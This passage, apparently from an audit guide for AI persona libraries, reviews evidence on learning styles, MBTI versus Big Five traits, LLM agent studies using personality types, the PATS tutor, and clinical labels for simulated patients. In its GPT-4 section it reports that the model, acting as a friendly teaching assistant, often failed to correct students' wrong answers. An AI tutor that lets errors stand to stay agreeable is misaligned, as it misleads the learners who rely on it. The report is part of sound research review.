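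Researchers who study visual and auditory learners also have trouble finding pure examples. Of the studies that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger pooled, 85% excluded people whose scores did not allow a confident classification. One experiment kept 34 children and dropped 73 whose visual and auditory preferences were similar. A persona library in which every pupil is either visual or auditory would not represent most of those children.

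### The crossover test

Even a stable type might be irrelevant to teaching. Pashler and colleagues set four requirements for evidence that it matters:

1. The researchers divide learners into groups by learning style.
2. They randomly assign the learners in each group to different teaching methods.
3. Everyone takes the same test at the end.
4. The method that gives the best average result for one group is different from the method that is best for the other.

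The fourth requirement is the crossover interaction. Suppose pupils learn fractions from either diagrams or speech and then take the same test. Visual learners average 80 after diagrams and 70 after speech, while auditory learners average 75 after diagrams and 65 after speech. Diagrams add ten points for both groups, so a school should use diagrams with everyone and has no reason to ask about learning styles. A school that tested only the visual learners might mistakenly conclude that matching works.

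Other invented scores show what would and would not support matching:

| Visual learners: diagrams / speech | Auditory learners: diagrams / speech | Does it support matching? |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 70 | 75 / 65 | No. Diagrams are better for both groups. |
| 80 / 70 | 65 / 75 | Yes. Each group does best with a different method. |
| 80 / 70 | 50 / 60 | Yes. Auditory learners score lower overall but still do best with speech. |
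| 90 / 70 | 72 / 70 | No. Diagrams help visual learners much more, but they are better for both groups. |

In the last row, matching raises visual learners' scores by 20 points and lowers auditory learners' scores by two. The average gain of nine points is easy to misread as a benefit to both groups, but the auditory learners would do better if the teacher ignored their label.

The test that Pashler and colleagues set is also weaker than what most believers in learning styles claim. They would accept a crossover even if each group did best with the method that didn't match its supposed style, since a teacher could use that too. In a footnote they agree that a method that helped one group and made no difference to the other might justify sorting pupils, but they found no such result in the learning-styles literature.

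### Experiments with real learners

Pashler and colleagues found only one study, by Sternberg and colleagues, that might pass their test. Sternberg's team sorted gifted high-school students by whether their strength was analytical, creative or practical, and gave them a psychology course that emphasised one kind of thinking. Students whose course matched their strength did better on two of three kinds of assessment. But only 112 of the 324 students had a clear enough strength for this comparison, and the researchers removed outlying scores without giving specific reasons. The three strengths also have little to do with the learning styles that companies sell to schools.

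Massa and Mayer tested the idea of visual and verbal learners more directly, using an electronics lesson. Some students received help screens with extra text, and others received help screens with diagrams. The researchers sorted the students by nearly 20 measures of preference and ability, and found no benefit from matching the help screens to the students on any of them. The number of measures matters because a defender of learning styles can always say that a failed experiment used the wrong questionnaire.

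Cook and colleagues studied trainee doctors, so their result is especially relevant to a tutor like ClinTutor-R1. They predicted that "sensing" learners would do better if they saw a clinical problem before the information needed to solve it, and that "intuitive" learners would do better with the information first. They tested this with 123 residents on four topics and found no support for it.

Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal designed two experiments to meet Pashler and colleagues' requirements. In the first, published in 2015, adults either read or listened to passages from a history book and then answered written questions. *Providing Instruction Based on Students' Learning Style Preferences Does Not Improve Learning* (2020) describes the second, in which fifth-graders read some texts from a standardised comprehension test and listened to others.

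Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger give the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Here, a positive *g* means learners did better with the matching lesson.

| Experiment | Group | Number of learners | Effect of matching (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2015 | Auditory | 21 | −0.25 on the first test, −0.24 on the second |
| Adults, 2015 | Visual | 20 | −0.11 on the first test, −0.20 on the second |
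| Fifth-graders, 2020 | Auditory | 12 | 0.17 |
| Fifth-graders, 2020 | Visual | 22 | −0.12 |

The adults did slightly worse with the matching lesson in every comparison. Both groups of children did slightly better when they listened. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The adult groups are also too small to rule out a useful benefit from matching, since each of their figures has a margin of error of about 0.8 either way, compared with about 0.3 for the children.

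Aslaksen and Lorås (2018), in *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, searched more than 1,000 records and found that only the 2015 experiment met all of Pashler and colleagues' criteria. A follower of Felder's model could still object that that experiment compared two kinds of words, but the objection doesn't apply to Massa and Mayer, who compared words with diagrams.

In *Another Nail in the Coffin for Learning Styles?* (2018), Husmann and O'Loughlin compared anatomy undergraduates' VARK results with their own accounts of how they studied privately and with their course grades. Students who studied in line with their supposed style did no better. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the students chose their own methods, but it covers a whole course, while most experiments last a single session.

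### Why the averages disagree

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's meta-analysis of 21 studies with 1,712 participants appears at first to support learning styles. Matching teaching to students' learning styles had an average benefit of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57), which they describe as small but statistically reliable. They found no clear sign that researchers had held back negative results.

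Matching can show an average benefit without a crossover, though, as in the last row of the invented scores. Something similar happened in one of the pooled studies, in which 62 learners of English read passages with definitions of new words in either text or audio. Auditory and visual learners both did better with audio, by about 2.2 and 1.4 respectively, on average across four measures. Matching therefore helped the auditory learners and hurt the visual learners, and averaging the two effects gives a benefit of about 0.4.

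Cuevas and Dawson's study, also in the meta-analysis, found the reverse pattern. They asked 183 students either to picture a series of statements or to think about how the words sounded. Picturing them worked much better for both visual and auditory learners.

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found crossovers in 11 of 42 outcome measures, or 26%. Their definition was generous, because it required only that matching have an effect above zero in two groups. One of the 11 had effects of 0.11 and 0.08, which could easily be noise. If matching did nothing and the two groups' results varied independently around zero, both would be positive about a quarter of the time by chance, so 26% is not convincing evidence that matching works. This benchmark is rough, because several measures often come from the same study, as four of the 11 crossovers do.

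Only five of the 21 studies met Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's quality standards, and most of the studies with crossovers did not. The main problem was that researchers hadn't reported how reliable their tests were, though the tests may have been sound. Neither study quality nor any other factor examined in the meta-analysis explained the differences between results. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger conclude that the benefits of matching instruction to learning styles are too small and too infrequent to justify wide use.

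Some older summaries report larger effects. John Hattie combined eight meta-analyses in 2009 and found an average effect of 0.41, according to Evidence for Learning's *Learning styles*. Hattie and O'Leary have since reviewed 17 meta-analyses and found that the larger effects came from studies that correlated learning styles with achievement, according to the abstract in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). The average correlation in those studies was 0.24, equivalent to an effect of about 0.5 by the usual conversion. Studies that tested matching had an average effect of only 0.04.

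Hattie and O'Leary argue that many of the correlational studies confuse styles with strategies. A strategy is something a student does, such as summarising a chapter or practising recall, and a teacher can teach it to anyone. Suppose a questionnaire labels students "reflective" if they review their notes. They may get better grades because reviewing notes helps, and an "active" student who started doing it might benefit as much. The correlation would be real, but it would be a reason to teach the habit to everyone.

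The figures of 0.04 and 0.31 differ widely, even though both describe matching. Differences in which studies the reviews included may explain part of the gap, and the results in Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's sample vary so widely that a few studies could change the average substantially. McGill (2025), in *Learning Styles*, contrasts Hattie and O'Leary with another recent meta-analysis that found learning styles improve achievement. Such a finding is relevant to the matching rule only if the underlying studies compared matched with mismatched lessons. The October 2025 update from the Education Endowment Foundation, which reviews research for schools, found no studies that met its criteria and rated the security of the evidence "extremely low".

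### What defenders claim

Felder claims less for his model than many of its users do. In *Are Learning Styles Invalid?*, Felder (2010) replies to Pashler and colleagues that the matching rule is irrelevant. A class contains students with different preferences, so a teacher can't match them all. Students also need the skills they would rather avoid. An engineer who likes theory, for example, still has to notice details. Felder therefore recommends balanced teaching, with pictures and words, theory and examples, and practice and time to think, which doesn't require the teacher to find out each student's style.

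Felder's first reason doesn't apply to an AI tutor that teaches one student at a time, because it could match its teaching to each student's style. His second reason applies more strongly, because such a tutor could let a student avoid diagrams, or text, for years.

Felder has not entirely given up the matching rule. He believes that students learn less when teaching badly mismatches their preferences, and cites studies in which intuitive students did better in theoretical engineering courses while sensing students did better in practical ones. The courses had different content and exams, so this apparent crossover may only show that some students are better at theory and others at practical work.

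A study by Zywno fits Felder's case for balance better. Zywno added multimedia material to an engineering course and compared the class with a conventional one. Students whom ordinary lectures were supposed to disadvantage, such as active and global learners, improved most relative to their earlier grades. A second study found the same result on three of the four scales. Since the whole class received the extra material, the finding supports richer teaching for everyone and gives no reason to label individuals.

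Other defenders argue that test scores are too narrow a measure. ASCD's *Responding to the Research* (2010) calls for studies of a wider range of benefits from learning-style assessments. Students may gain something from thinking about how they study. A developer who makes that argument should measure that benefit rather than reward a tutor for matching lessons to learning styles.

Felder also cautions that a preference for sensing doesn't indicate a person's skill at either sensing or intuition, and that researchers have validated his questionnaire only for people of college age and older. A developer who gives a simulated ten-year-old pupil a Felder-Silverman profile goes beyond what Felder supports.

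Felder's original model included a scale that distinguished students who like to start with general principles from those who like to start with a problem. He came to believe that nearly all students below graduate level learn better by starting with a problem, but he expected most of them to say they preferred starting with principles. He dropped the scale so that teachers could not use this preference to justify more lectures.

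### The grades

The grades differ between the sensory types and Felder's model, mainly because Felder claims less.

| Claim | VAK and VARK | Felder-Silverman |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of preferences | Supported | Supported |
| Existence of distinct types | Mixed: many people fit no type clearly | Not claimed: the scales are continuous |
| Stability | Mixed: preferences persist, but mild ones can change category | Mixed, for the same reason |
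| Measurement | Mixed: the studies use many questionnaires with different cut-offs | Mixed: scores are fairly repeatable, but mostly rest on self-description |
| Prediction | Mixed: preferences predict some choices, but not ability | Mixed: profiles differ between fields of study |
| Matching rule | Contradicted | Contradicted for visual/verbal; one negative study for sensing/intuitive; no sound test found for the other two scales |

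The table grades the sensory types "contradicted" because the better-designed experiments found no benefit where the theory requires a clear one. That grade is a judgment, and an auditor could defend "mixed" by pointing to the seven studies with at least one apparent crossover. Either grade would rule out rewarding a tutor for matching instruction to learning style.

Kolb's types are harder to judge. Cook and colleagues' sensing/intuitive distinction resembles Kolb's concrete/abstract dimension, so their result counts against one version of matching instruction to learning style. But Pashler and colleagues warn that many learning-style theories have never been properly tested, and it would be wrong to treat all 71 schemes as disproved.

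Pupils do differ in ways that matter for teaching. Pashler and colleagues point to prior knowledge, which affects what kind of instruction works best. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger note that adding pictures to words tends to help students who know little about a subject more than those who know a lot. Some evidence therefore supports a tutor that gives beginners more diagrams, whatever learning style they report.

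### An early attempt with GPT-4

In *Quantifying learning-style adaptation in effectiveness of LLM teaching* (2024), Weijers, Fidelis de Castilho and colleagues set out to test whether an AI tutor could use learning styles to teach better. They wrote four prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4, each describing the likes and dislikes of one type of student. The four types are similar to Kolb's and cover students who learn by experiencing, conceptualising, applying or creating. The researchers planned a trial with about 100 students but had not run it when they published, so the paper has no results from learners.

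Weijers and colleagues also checked whether the tutor taught differently for each learning style. They ran each of the four style prompts 25 times on the same computer science question and compared the meanings of the 100 replies numerically. The replies did not form four distinct groups. When they had GPT-4 sort the unlabeled replies by style, it put 79 under "learning by applying" and only one under "learning by creating", although there were 25 of each. GPT-4 may have been a poor judge of its own replies, but the numerical comparison also suggests that the four labels produced rather similar teaching. Newer models may well separate the styles more clearly.

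The researchers also found that GPT-4, in its role as a friendly teaching assistant, often failed to correct students' wrong answers. It became more consistent after they told it to solve the problem itself before replying. That instruction would probably help students regardless of their learning style.

The planned trial was poorly suited to testing the matching rule. Half the students were to receive material for their own style and the other half standard material. If the first group learned more, the tailored prompts might have been better for students of any style. A proper test also needs students who receive material written for a style other than their own. The plan mentions a placebo group, which could have served this purpose if its members received such material.

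### Who believes it, and what the label does

*The Prevalence of Pseudoscientific Ideas and Neuromyths Among Sports Coaches* cites a review of surveys from the UK, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and China, in which more than 90% of teachers agreed that students learn better when teaching matches their preferred style. Researchers have helped to sustain this belief. *The Learning Styles Myth is Thriving in Higher Education* examined 109 recent papers and found that 89% reached a positive conclusion about learning styles, although only one described a test of matching. Hattie told EducationHQ, in *The nonsense learning styles myth has made a huge comeback*, that he and O'Leary kept finding learning preferences on the websites of Australian and American teacher-training programmes, with no indication that they were disputed. Language models also learn from such text, and may write the same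 belief into personas.

Teachers who believe in matching lessons to students' learning styles do not always act on that belief. In *Why educators endorse a neuromyth*, 82.5% of 57 educators agreed that matching helps, but only 45.6% chose a lesson plan based on learning styles over one that used several kinds of material for everyone. A simulated teacher who always matches would do so more often than these educators chose to.

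The labels can also change how people judge a child. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger cite research in which people saw visual learners as more intelligent and better at school than hands-on learners. They suggest this may come from a belief that learning styles are inborn. If so, a "kinesthetic" label could lead a teacher, or an AI tutor trained on similar assumptions, to expect less of a pupil before seeing any of the pupil's work.

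Learners may also respond to the labels themselves. In another experiment that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger describe, students took a learning-styles questionnaire and received a false result labelling them as visualisers or verbalisers. They scored higher when their lesson matched the false label, but matching it to the style the questionnaire recorded made no difference. The false label worked like a placebo, presumably by changing what the students expected.

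This may also have inflated the results of ordinary matching studies, most of which gave participants the questionnaire before the lesson. A developer who used the labels on purpose might get pupils to try harder, because they believe in the lesson, but pupils who think they can learn in only one way will probably stop practising the others. Felder warns on his *Index of Learning Styles* page that using his own questionnaire to decide who is suited to a subject is misleading at best, and can be harmful if a student changes course or career because of it.

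Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger also advise against treating a learning style as a feature of a cultural group. A persona generator can do this unintentionally if an LLM fills in a pupil's learning style after reading the pupil's ethnicity. Auditors should therefore check whether the learning-style labels in a finished persona library vary with ethnicity, even when the specification doesn't link the two.

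## Personality types and traits in personas

Many persona specifications describe personality, either alongside learning style or instead of it. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on personality in language models has relied mostly on the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI). The evidence for the Big Five is much stronger, but developers can misuse either system.

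### Sixteen types and a cut-off

The MBTI is a questionnaire with four scales: extraversion or introversion (E/I), sensing or intuition (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P), roughly a preference for planning or for spontaneity. One letter from each scale makes a type, such as INTJ. The *MBTI Form M Manual Supplement* (Schaubhut, Herk and Thompson, 2009), from the test's publisher, states that a person "inherently belongs to one of the 16 types". This is a strong claim because it implies that the types exist as separate kinds of people, so that introverts are not just people with less extraversion.

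Suppose a questionnaire scores extraversion from 0 to 100 and gives an E to anyone who scores 50 or more and an I to everyone else. Ana scores 50, Ben scores 49 and Carl scores 10. A persona generator that receives only the letters will make Ana outgoing and both Ben and Carl reserved, although Ben's score is one point from Ana's and 39 points from Carl's. As on Felder's scales, one changed answer next month could change Ana's label.

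The risk of a flip depends on how closely scores from two sittings agree. Schaubhut and colleagues report on 409 people who took the MBTI twice, from less than a week to more than four years apart. The correlations between the two sittings were 0.67 to 0.73 on the four scales. At 0.73, the figure for extraversion, Ana has about an even chance of keeping her letter, while Carl has a 98% chance. If scores follow a normal curve centered on the cut-off, the share of people who keep their letter is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the retest correlation, or 76% for extraversion. If the four scales are independent, only about 31% of people would keep their whole type. The true figure is probably higher, because people do not divide evenly on every scale.

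Older studies found similar results. Pittenger, a critic who reviewed the evidence in 1993 and 2005, cites research in which about half of the people who retook the test after five weeks got at least one different letter.

Separate types should also produce two clusters of scores, with few people in between. McCrae and Costa looked for such types in 1989 and found no support for them. In 2002, Bess and Harvey traced an apparent pair of clusters in MBTI scores to a setting in the scoring software.

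McCrae and Costa also compared the MBTI with the Big Five. The E/I scale correlated with extraversion, and S/N with openness, at about 0.7. T/F correlated with agreeableness, and J/P with conscientiousness, at a little under 0.5. Furnham found a broadly similar overlap in 1996. The MBTI's scales therefore measure real differences between people, but reducing each score to a letter loses much of the information. No scale closely matches neuroticism, so a four-letter type is little help in judging whether a simulated patient or pupil is anxious.

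### The defenders' reply

The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Instrument* argues that critics judge a theory of types by the standards of a theory of traits. The MBTI sorts people by preference without measuring how strong the preference is. The foundation cites a global sample of 1,721 adults whose scores on two tests, taken 6 to 15 weeks apart, correlated at 0.81 to 0.86. It also cites a 2002 meta-analysis by Capraro, which found reliabilities of about 0.80 to 0.87, though the thinking/feeling scale went as low as 0.64 in some samples. Schaubhut and colleagues add that critics have mostly attacked older versions of the test.

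Correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 are good and show that MBTI results aren't random, but they don't justify sorting people into types. By the formula above, they mean that about 80% to 83% of people keep any one letter, and 41% to 47% keep all four. Schaubhut and colleagues also calculated the correlations from continuous scores, which users are supposed to ignore under type theory, so the evidence of reliability is for those scores rather than for the types.

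Their comparison with other questionnaires rather favors the MBTI. They conclude that it is at least as reliable as the others, using four-week correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 from the earlier manual, but the correlations they list for the Big Five, 0.75 to 0.83, are over three months. In their own newer sample, the MBTI's correlations were only 0.67 to 0.76 when people retook it after four weeks to six months.

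The foundation also refers to Moyle and Hackston's 2018 case for "experiential validity", roughly the idea that a test is worthwhile if people find its results useful for understanding themselves. This may be a fair defence of using the test in a staff workshop, but it does not justify putting the types in a persona, because a simulated customer has no self-knowledge to gain.

Recent research has not filled the gaps. Erford's 2025 synthesis of 25 years of studies examined the test's internal consistency and its agreement with six other personality instruments, according to *From the Editor* in the foundation's research digest. The digest's summary, *A 25 Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers Briggs*, notes that, apart from the manual, Erford's sample contained no retest studies and no studies of structural validity (whether answers group together as the theory predicts). It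 adds that Erford missed several retest studies from the early 2000s.

### What supports the Big Five

The Big Five scores each person on every trait instead of sorting people into types. These scores are fairly stable in adults. In 2000, Roberts and DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies and found that people's rank order on personality traits, measured several years apart, correlated at 0.64 around age 30 and 0.74 after 50. The correlation was only 0.31 in childhood, so a fixed personality is less realistic in a simulated child than in a simulated adult.

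The traits also predict behavior, though modestly. In 2019 Soto repeated 78 published tests of links between personality and life outcomes, and 87% of the replications succeeded, with effects about three quarters as large as the originals. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Poropat found a correlation of roughly 0.2 between conscientiousness and grades, largely independent of intelligence. A correlation of that size is useful for describing thousands of students but is very little help in predicting how any one of them will do, so it would be a mistake to write a persona in which low conscientiousness guarantees failure.

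The Big Five model has weaknesses. The foundation is right that a 2016 review by Gnambs found both good and poor reliability for the same Big Five questionnaire in different samples. Borsboom's objection to treating the five trait groups as causes of behavior also stands. A high neuroticism score is not a diagnosis of a disorder, because neuroticism is a normal trait.

| Claim | MBTI types | Big Five traits |
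|---|---|---|
| Existence | Contradicted for separate types; supported for differences along the scales | Supported for the differences; mixed on whether the traits cause behavior |
| Stability | Mixed: scores are fairly stable, whole types much less so | Supported in adults; mixed in children |
| Measurement | Mixed: the scales are consistent, but letters are unreliable near the cut-off | Mostly supported, though reliability varies between samples |
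| Prediction | Mixed: the scales overlap with traits that predict outcomes, but letters lose information | Supported, with modest effects |
| Matching rule | Untested in the agent studies described below | Untested in the form described below |

Developers can easily turn valid traits back into invalid types by splitting scores at a cut-off. The tutoring system PATS, for example, labels a pupil "high" on a trait if the score is above 3 on a five-point scale. Labelling each of five traits high or low produces 32 profiles. As with the MBTI, pupils with nearly identical scores can get different labels if they fall on either side of a cut-off.

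### Where agent research puts the types

Researchers who use the MBTI often cite its simplicity. An auditor who finds it in a paper or specification should check whether the type is assigned to the agent or the simulated user, and whether the personas are used to train a model.

*Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (Besta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) presents MBTI-in-Thoughts, which gives the agent itself a Myers-Briggs type by prompting the model to act as one of the 16 types, without any training. Agents with "feeling" types wrote more emotional stories, while those with "thinking" types kept to more rigid strategies in games. The types made hardly any difference on many standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

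To check that the prompts worked, Besta and colleagues had the primed agents take the 60-question test from the website 16Personalities. Their answers separated clearly on three scales and less clearly on S/N. But each test prompt also included four example answers that fitted the assigned type, which helped the agents. The researchers acknowledge criticism of the MBTI and reply that its four scales can be treated as continuous. That is a sensible answer to the cut-off problem, but their framework still gives each agent a fixed type.

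*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) also assigns personality types to agents but trains no models. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Agents with "feeling" types cooperated 76.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% for "thinking" types.

The prompts also add traits to the type. The INTJ description includes a dislike of being controlled by others, and the ENTJ description says the agent "likes to control the situation". Three of the eight "feeling" descriptions tell the agent to value "harmony and cooperation", and the game then measures cooperation. An auditor should list each of these phrases as a separate claim, because none of them follows from a letter in the type code.

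The effect persisted when Qiu removed the descriptions and supplied only the label, and the agents' behavior became slightly more polarized. The publisher's official descriptions produced much the same pattern as Qiu's. The model had evidently learned the stereotypes already. In another test, agents with no type of their own saw only their opponent's label, and they cooperated more with "feeling" types and defected more against "thinking" types. Deleting the descriptions from a persona library would therefore not be enough to remove the effect if the labels stayed in.

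Qiu's paper offers suggestions for designing online communities, such as encouraging "feeling" and "judging" traits in influential users. It also warns, with better justification, against extrapolating too far from the agents to human society.

*Exploring Personality-Aware Interactions in Salesperson Dialogue Agents* (Cheng, Chang and Chen, 2025) applies the types to the customers rather than the agent. ChatGPT wrote 80 customer personas, ten for each of the eight letters, from lists of typical habits. Extraverts, for example, "act before thinking it through". Another language model played the customers in 400 conversations with SalesAgent, an existing sales agent that the researchers tested without further training.

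The paper's introduction presents GPT-4's ratings of how natural the conversations sounded as success rates, giving 82.7% for extraverted customers and 62.1% for judging ones. The actual success rates, reported in the results, are 42% and 40%. Intuitive customers had the highest rate, at 50%, and feeling customers the lowest, at 36%. With about 50 conversations per letter, two letters would need to differ by roughly 20 points to stand out from chance, so even this 14-point gap could be due to chance.

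Cheng and colleagues nevertheless suggest that customers typed as thinking and judging may need more structured and persuasive strategies. They did not test an agent that matches its strategy to personality type in this way. If a company used these customers to train a sales agent, the agent might learn to push harder whenever someone sounded organized.

The one study here that trains on the types is *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*. It fine-tuned two small models on about 582,000 text samples, mostly forum posts with MBTI labels. The rest were everyday dialogues labeled by a classifier. LLM judges identified the portrayed types less accurately for the fine-tuned models than for the same models given only a prompt. The judges also agreed poorly with one another. On S/N, their agreement was between 0.02 and 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result is weak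 evidence about whether better data would have helped, but it gives developers no reason to train on these labels.

| Study | Who has the type? | What did the researchers train? |
|---|---|---|
| Besta and colleagues | The agent | Nothing |
| Qiu | The agents, who can usually also see their opponent's type | Nothing |
| Cheng and colleagues | The simulated customer | Nothing; the sales agent already existed |
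| *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* | Both speakers in simulated dialogues | Two models that portray the types |

None of these studies trains an agent against typed users, so they cannot show what such training would do.

### A sound trait with an untested rule

*PATS* (Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the better-supported Big Five. Its tutor chooses among 17 teaching strategies according to the pupil's personality. Pupils low in conscientiousness get small steps, games and frequent quizzes. Extraverts get a friendly tone and role-play, and introverts get a choice of replies. Before responding, the tutor selects one of the pupil's traits, picks one or more strategies listed for it, and plans how to use them.

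Rules that match teaching methods to Big Five traits could be wrong even if all the evidence for the Big Five is right. Conscientious pupils may well get better grades year after year, but that doesn't show which teaching method suits them. Frequent quizzes might help everyone equally. Like learning-styles rules, these rules need evidence of a crossover, where one method works better for pupils high in a trait and another works better for pupils low in it.

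Most of the sources cited for the taxonomy are about other questions. Rooein and colleagues recommend quizzes for unconscientious pupils, citing work by Szpunar and colleagues, who found that short tests improved learning from online lectures, which is a finding about a method rather than personality. The description of extraverted learners comes from a study of distance education and the personality of staff. The reference for friendly tone is McCrae and Costa's general account of the five-factor theory. Busato and colleagues, cited for several strategies, studied how learning styles, personality and motivation are related in higher education, so the taxonomy also draws on some of the learning-styles literature.

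The literature behind the taxonomy even includes Massa and Mayer's study of an electronics lesson, which found no benefit from matching help screens to learners. A study by Retny and colleagues of role-play and personality in eleventh-graders looks closer to the evidence needed, but the PATS paper cites it only as a source for role-play and does not report a crossover from it.

Some of the trait descriptions are doubtful too. Highly agreeable pupils are described as "creative, open-minded, curious", almost the same words used for high openness, although the two traits are supposed to be distinct. Introverts are described as "reluctant, hesitant, inarticulate", but a quiet child can write beautifully.

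### Why the teachers' preference is not enough

Rooein and colleagues tested the PATS tutor on simulated third-graders who had to describe a picture or discuss a story. They covered all 32 profiles and compared PATS with two simpler tutors, one of which was also given the pupil's personality but no list of strategies. Four experienced teachers then compared 40 pairs of conversations and preferred PATS on all five questions, including which tutor was more motivating and which suited the pupil's personality better.

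This is decent evidence that teachers like the conversations PATS produces. In an earlier, larger comparison, teachers recruited online preferred PATS by a smaller margin, choosing it about 54–55% of the time. They agreed little with one another, and the pass rate on attention checks was only 42%. The instructions also told them that a tutor might offer choices to introverts and playful role-play to extraverts. These are two of the taxonomy's rules, so the teachers knew what adaptation was supposed to look like.

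The online teachers particularly liked conversations with role-play or a friendly tone, but they might have liked these with any pupil. Motivational encouragement and step-by-step help made up about 60% of the strategies PATS used, and neither is unusual in teaching an eight-year-old. The study did not compare PATS with a tutor that planned just as carefully but used strategies meant for the opposite personality, so PATS may simply have had better teaching methods.

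No one measured learning either. The pupils were language models and the teachers judged transcripts, so the teachers' preference, like the ratings of ClinTutor-R1, can't show that real pupils would learn more. Rooein and colleagues accept that examining long-term effects on learning would require studies in schools.

The paper uses personality scores for 110 real Italian high-school students and 281 of their chats with a GPT-4o tutor. One student apparently pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The paper says this was most likely due to low conscientiousness and suggests more motivation and some games. A boring assignment or a deadline could equally explain it. When a student's trait scores are already recorded, it is tempting to use them to explain whatever the student does.

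PATS uses only prompts, so its preferences have not been trained into a model. But Rooein and colleagues have released their annotated conversations, and developers commonly train models on pairs of replies in which one is marked as preferred. A tutor trained on such pairs could learn the taxonomy's rules even if the taxonomy itself were not in the training data.

### How language models portray personality

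Language models can exaggerate even a valid trait when they act it out. In Qiu's games, the gap between "feeling" and "thinking" agents is about three times the typical spread within each group. A correlation of 0.2, like the one between conscientiousness and grades, would separate high and low scorers by less than half of the spread within each group. Qiu did not run the games with people, so the exact amount of exaggeration is unknown, but human personalities rarely divide so neatly. The size of the gap also depends on the model. With Google's Gemma, "feeling" agents cooperated 57.8% of the time and "thinking" agents 2.1%, while with a small Qwen model the gap was much smaller.

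The simulated pupils in PATS are consistent by design. For every turn, the model writes five possible replies, and a second prompt picks the one that best fits the pupil's personality. Real pupils are less consistent. An anxious girl may be confident when she talks about horses, and an organized boy sometimes forgets his homework. A tutor trained only on the most typical of five replies will seldom encounter such exceptions, and may infer a pupil's whole personality from one remark.

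The selection did not make every trait detectable. When GPT-4o tried to infer the pupils' traits from test conversations, it achieved an F1 score of 93% for agreeableness on the picture task but only 51% for conscientiousness, about what random guessing would achieve. F1 penalises both missed and false identifications. PATS received the pupil's profile directly, but a tutor in a real classroom would have to infer it unless every pupil took a personality test first.

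Adding detail to personas does not necessarily make them more distinct. Bhattacharyya and colleagues started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. They measured how far apart the personas were in the model's internal representations. In one large Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the most detailed. Personas from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, which have many more fields, averaged 5.25. These distances do not measure behavior, and the study did not vary Big Five scores, so the results leave open how trait prompts work.

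It did compare the models' answers with those of real people, though. If the simulation were faithful, groups that disagree strongly in real life should also disagree strongly when a model plays them. Across political opinions, moral dilemmas and judgments of websites, the correlation between real and simulated disagreement was weak or negative. For GPT-4o's judgments of websites it was −0.37, so groups that differed more in real life tended to differ less in simulation.

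## Folk diagnoses and clinical labels in simulated patients

Many simulated patients have a clinical label as well as a personality. The label may be a recognized diagnosis, such as major depression, or one that psychiatrists dispute or have abandoned. Or it may be a folk diagnosis, an everyday category of disorder or character that sounds clinical. An auditor needs to know which kind it is, because evidence for a recognized diagnosis doesn't support a folk diagnosis with a similar name.

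The two main lists of recognized diagnoses are the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), from the American Psychiatric Association, and the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), from the World Health Organization. They sometimes differ. The fifth edition of the DSM (DSM-5), published in 2013, replaced hypochondriasis with two diagnoses, one for people with distressing bodily symptoms and one for people who fear illness but have few or no symptoms. The current ICD-11 still includes hypochondriasis. Narcissistic personality disorder is in DSM-5, but ICD-11 dropped it along with most other named personality disorders.

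| Phrase in a persona | Kind of label | What the auditor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Has major depression" | Recognized diagnosis | Which symptoms, and how severe? |
| "Has hypochondriasis" | Contested: retired from the DSM, kept in the ICD | Does the patient have many symptoms, or mainly a fear of illness? |
| "Is a narcissist" | Folk diagnosis that borrows a clinical name | What does this person do that others don't? |
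| "The Dramatizer" | Folk diagnosis | Is it meant as a recognized disorder, and would the patient meet the criteria? |
| "Left-brained" | Folk diagnosis | Does it mean more than a liking for logic? |

"The Dramatizer", from ClinTutor-R1's patient library, resembles histrionic personality disorder, a DSM diagnosis whose features include attention-seeking and rapidly changing emotions. But the DSM requires at least five of eight features, in a pattern that began by early adulthood, and a doctor who has just met someone with a sore elbow can't know whether the patient meets those criteria.

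### What a diagnosis claims

*Dimensional phenotype measurement in children with rare genetic conditions* explains that DSM-5 and ICD-11 base psychiatric diagnoses on a patient's signs and symptoms. For major depression, DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with daily life. The diagnosis means that the patient meets these criteria, but it doesn't identify a cause, describe the patient's character or predict how the patient will talk to a doctor.

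A diagnosis of major depression doesn't specify which symptoms a patient has. It requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, and 227 combinations qualify. Two patients with the diagnosis can share only one symptom. A persona that says only "has major depression" therefore leaves most of the clinical picture for the language model to fill in.

### How often clinicians agree

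The usual measure of agreement on a diagnosis is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale*, interviewers assessed 87 people twice for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They diagnosed 55 people both times and 21 neither time, and the result changed for the other 11, so the two interviews agreed in 87.4% of cases. Because most of the group had PTSD, random diagnoses in the same proportions would have agreed 57.6% of the time. Kappa is the improvement on chance divided by the largest possible improvement: (0.874 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.70.

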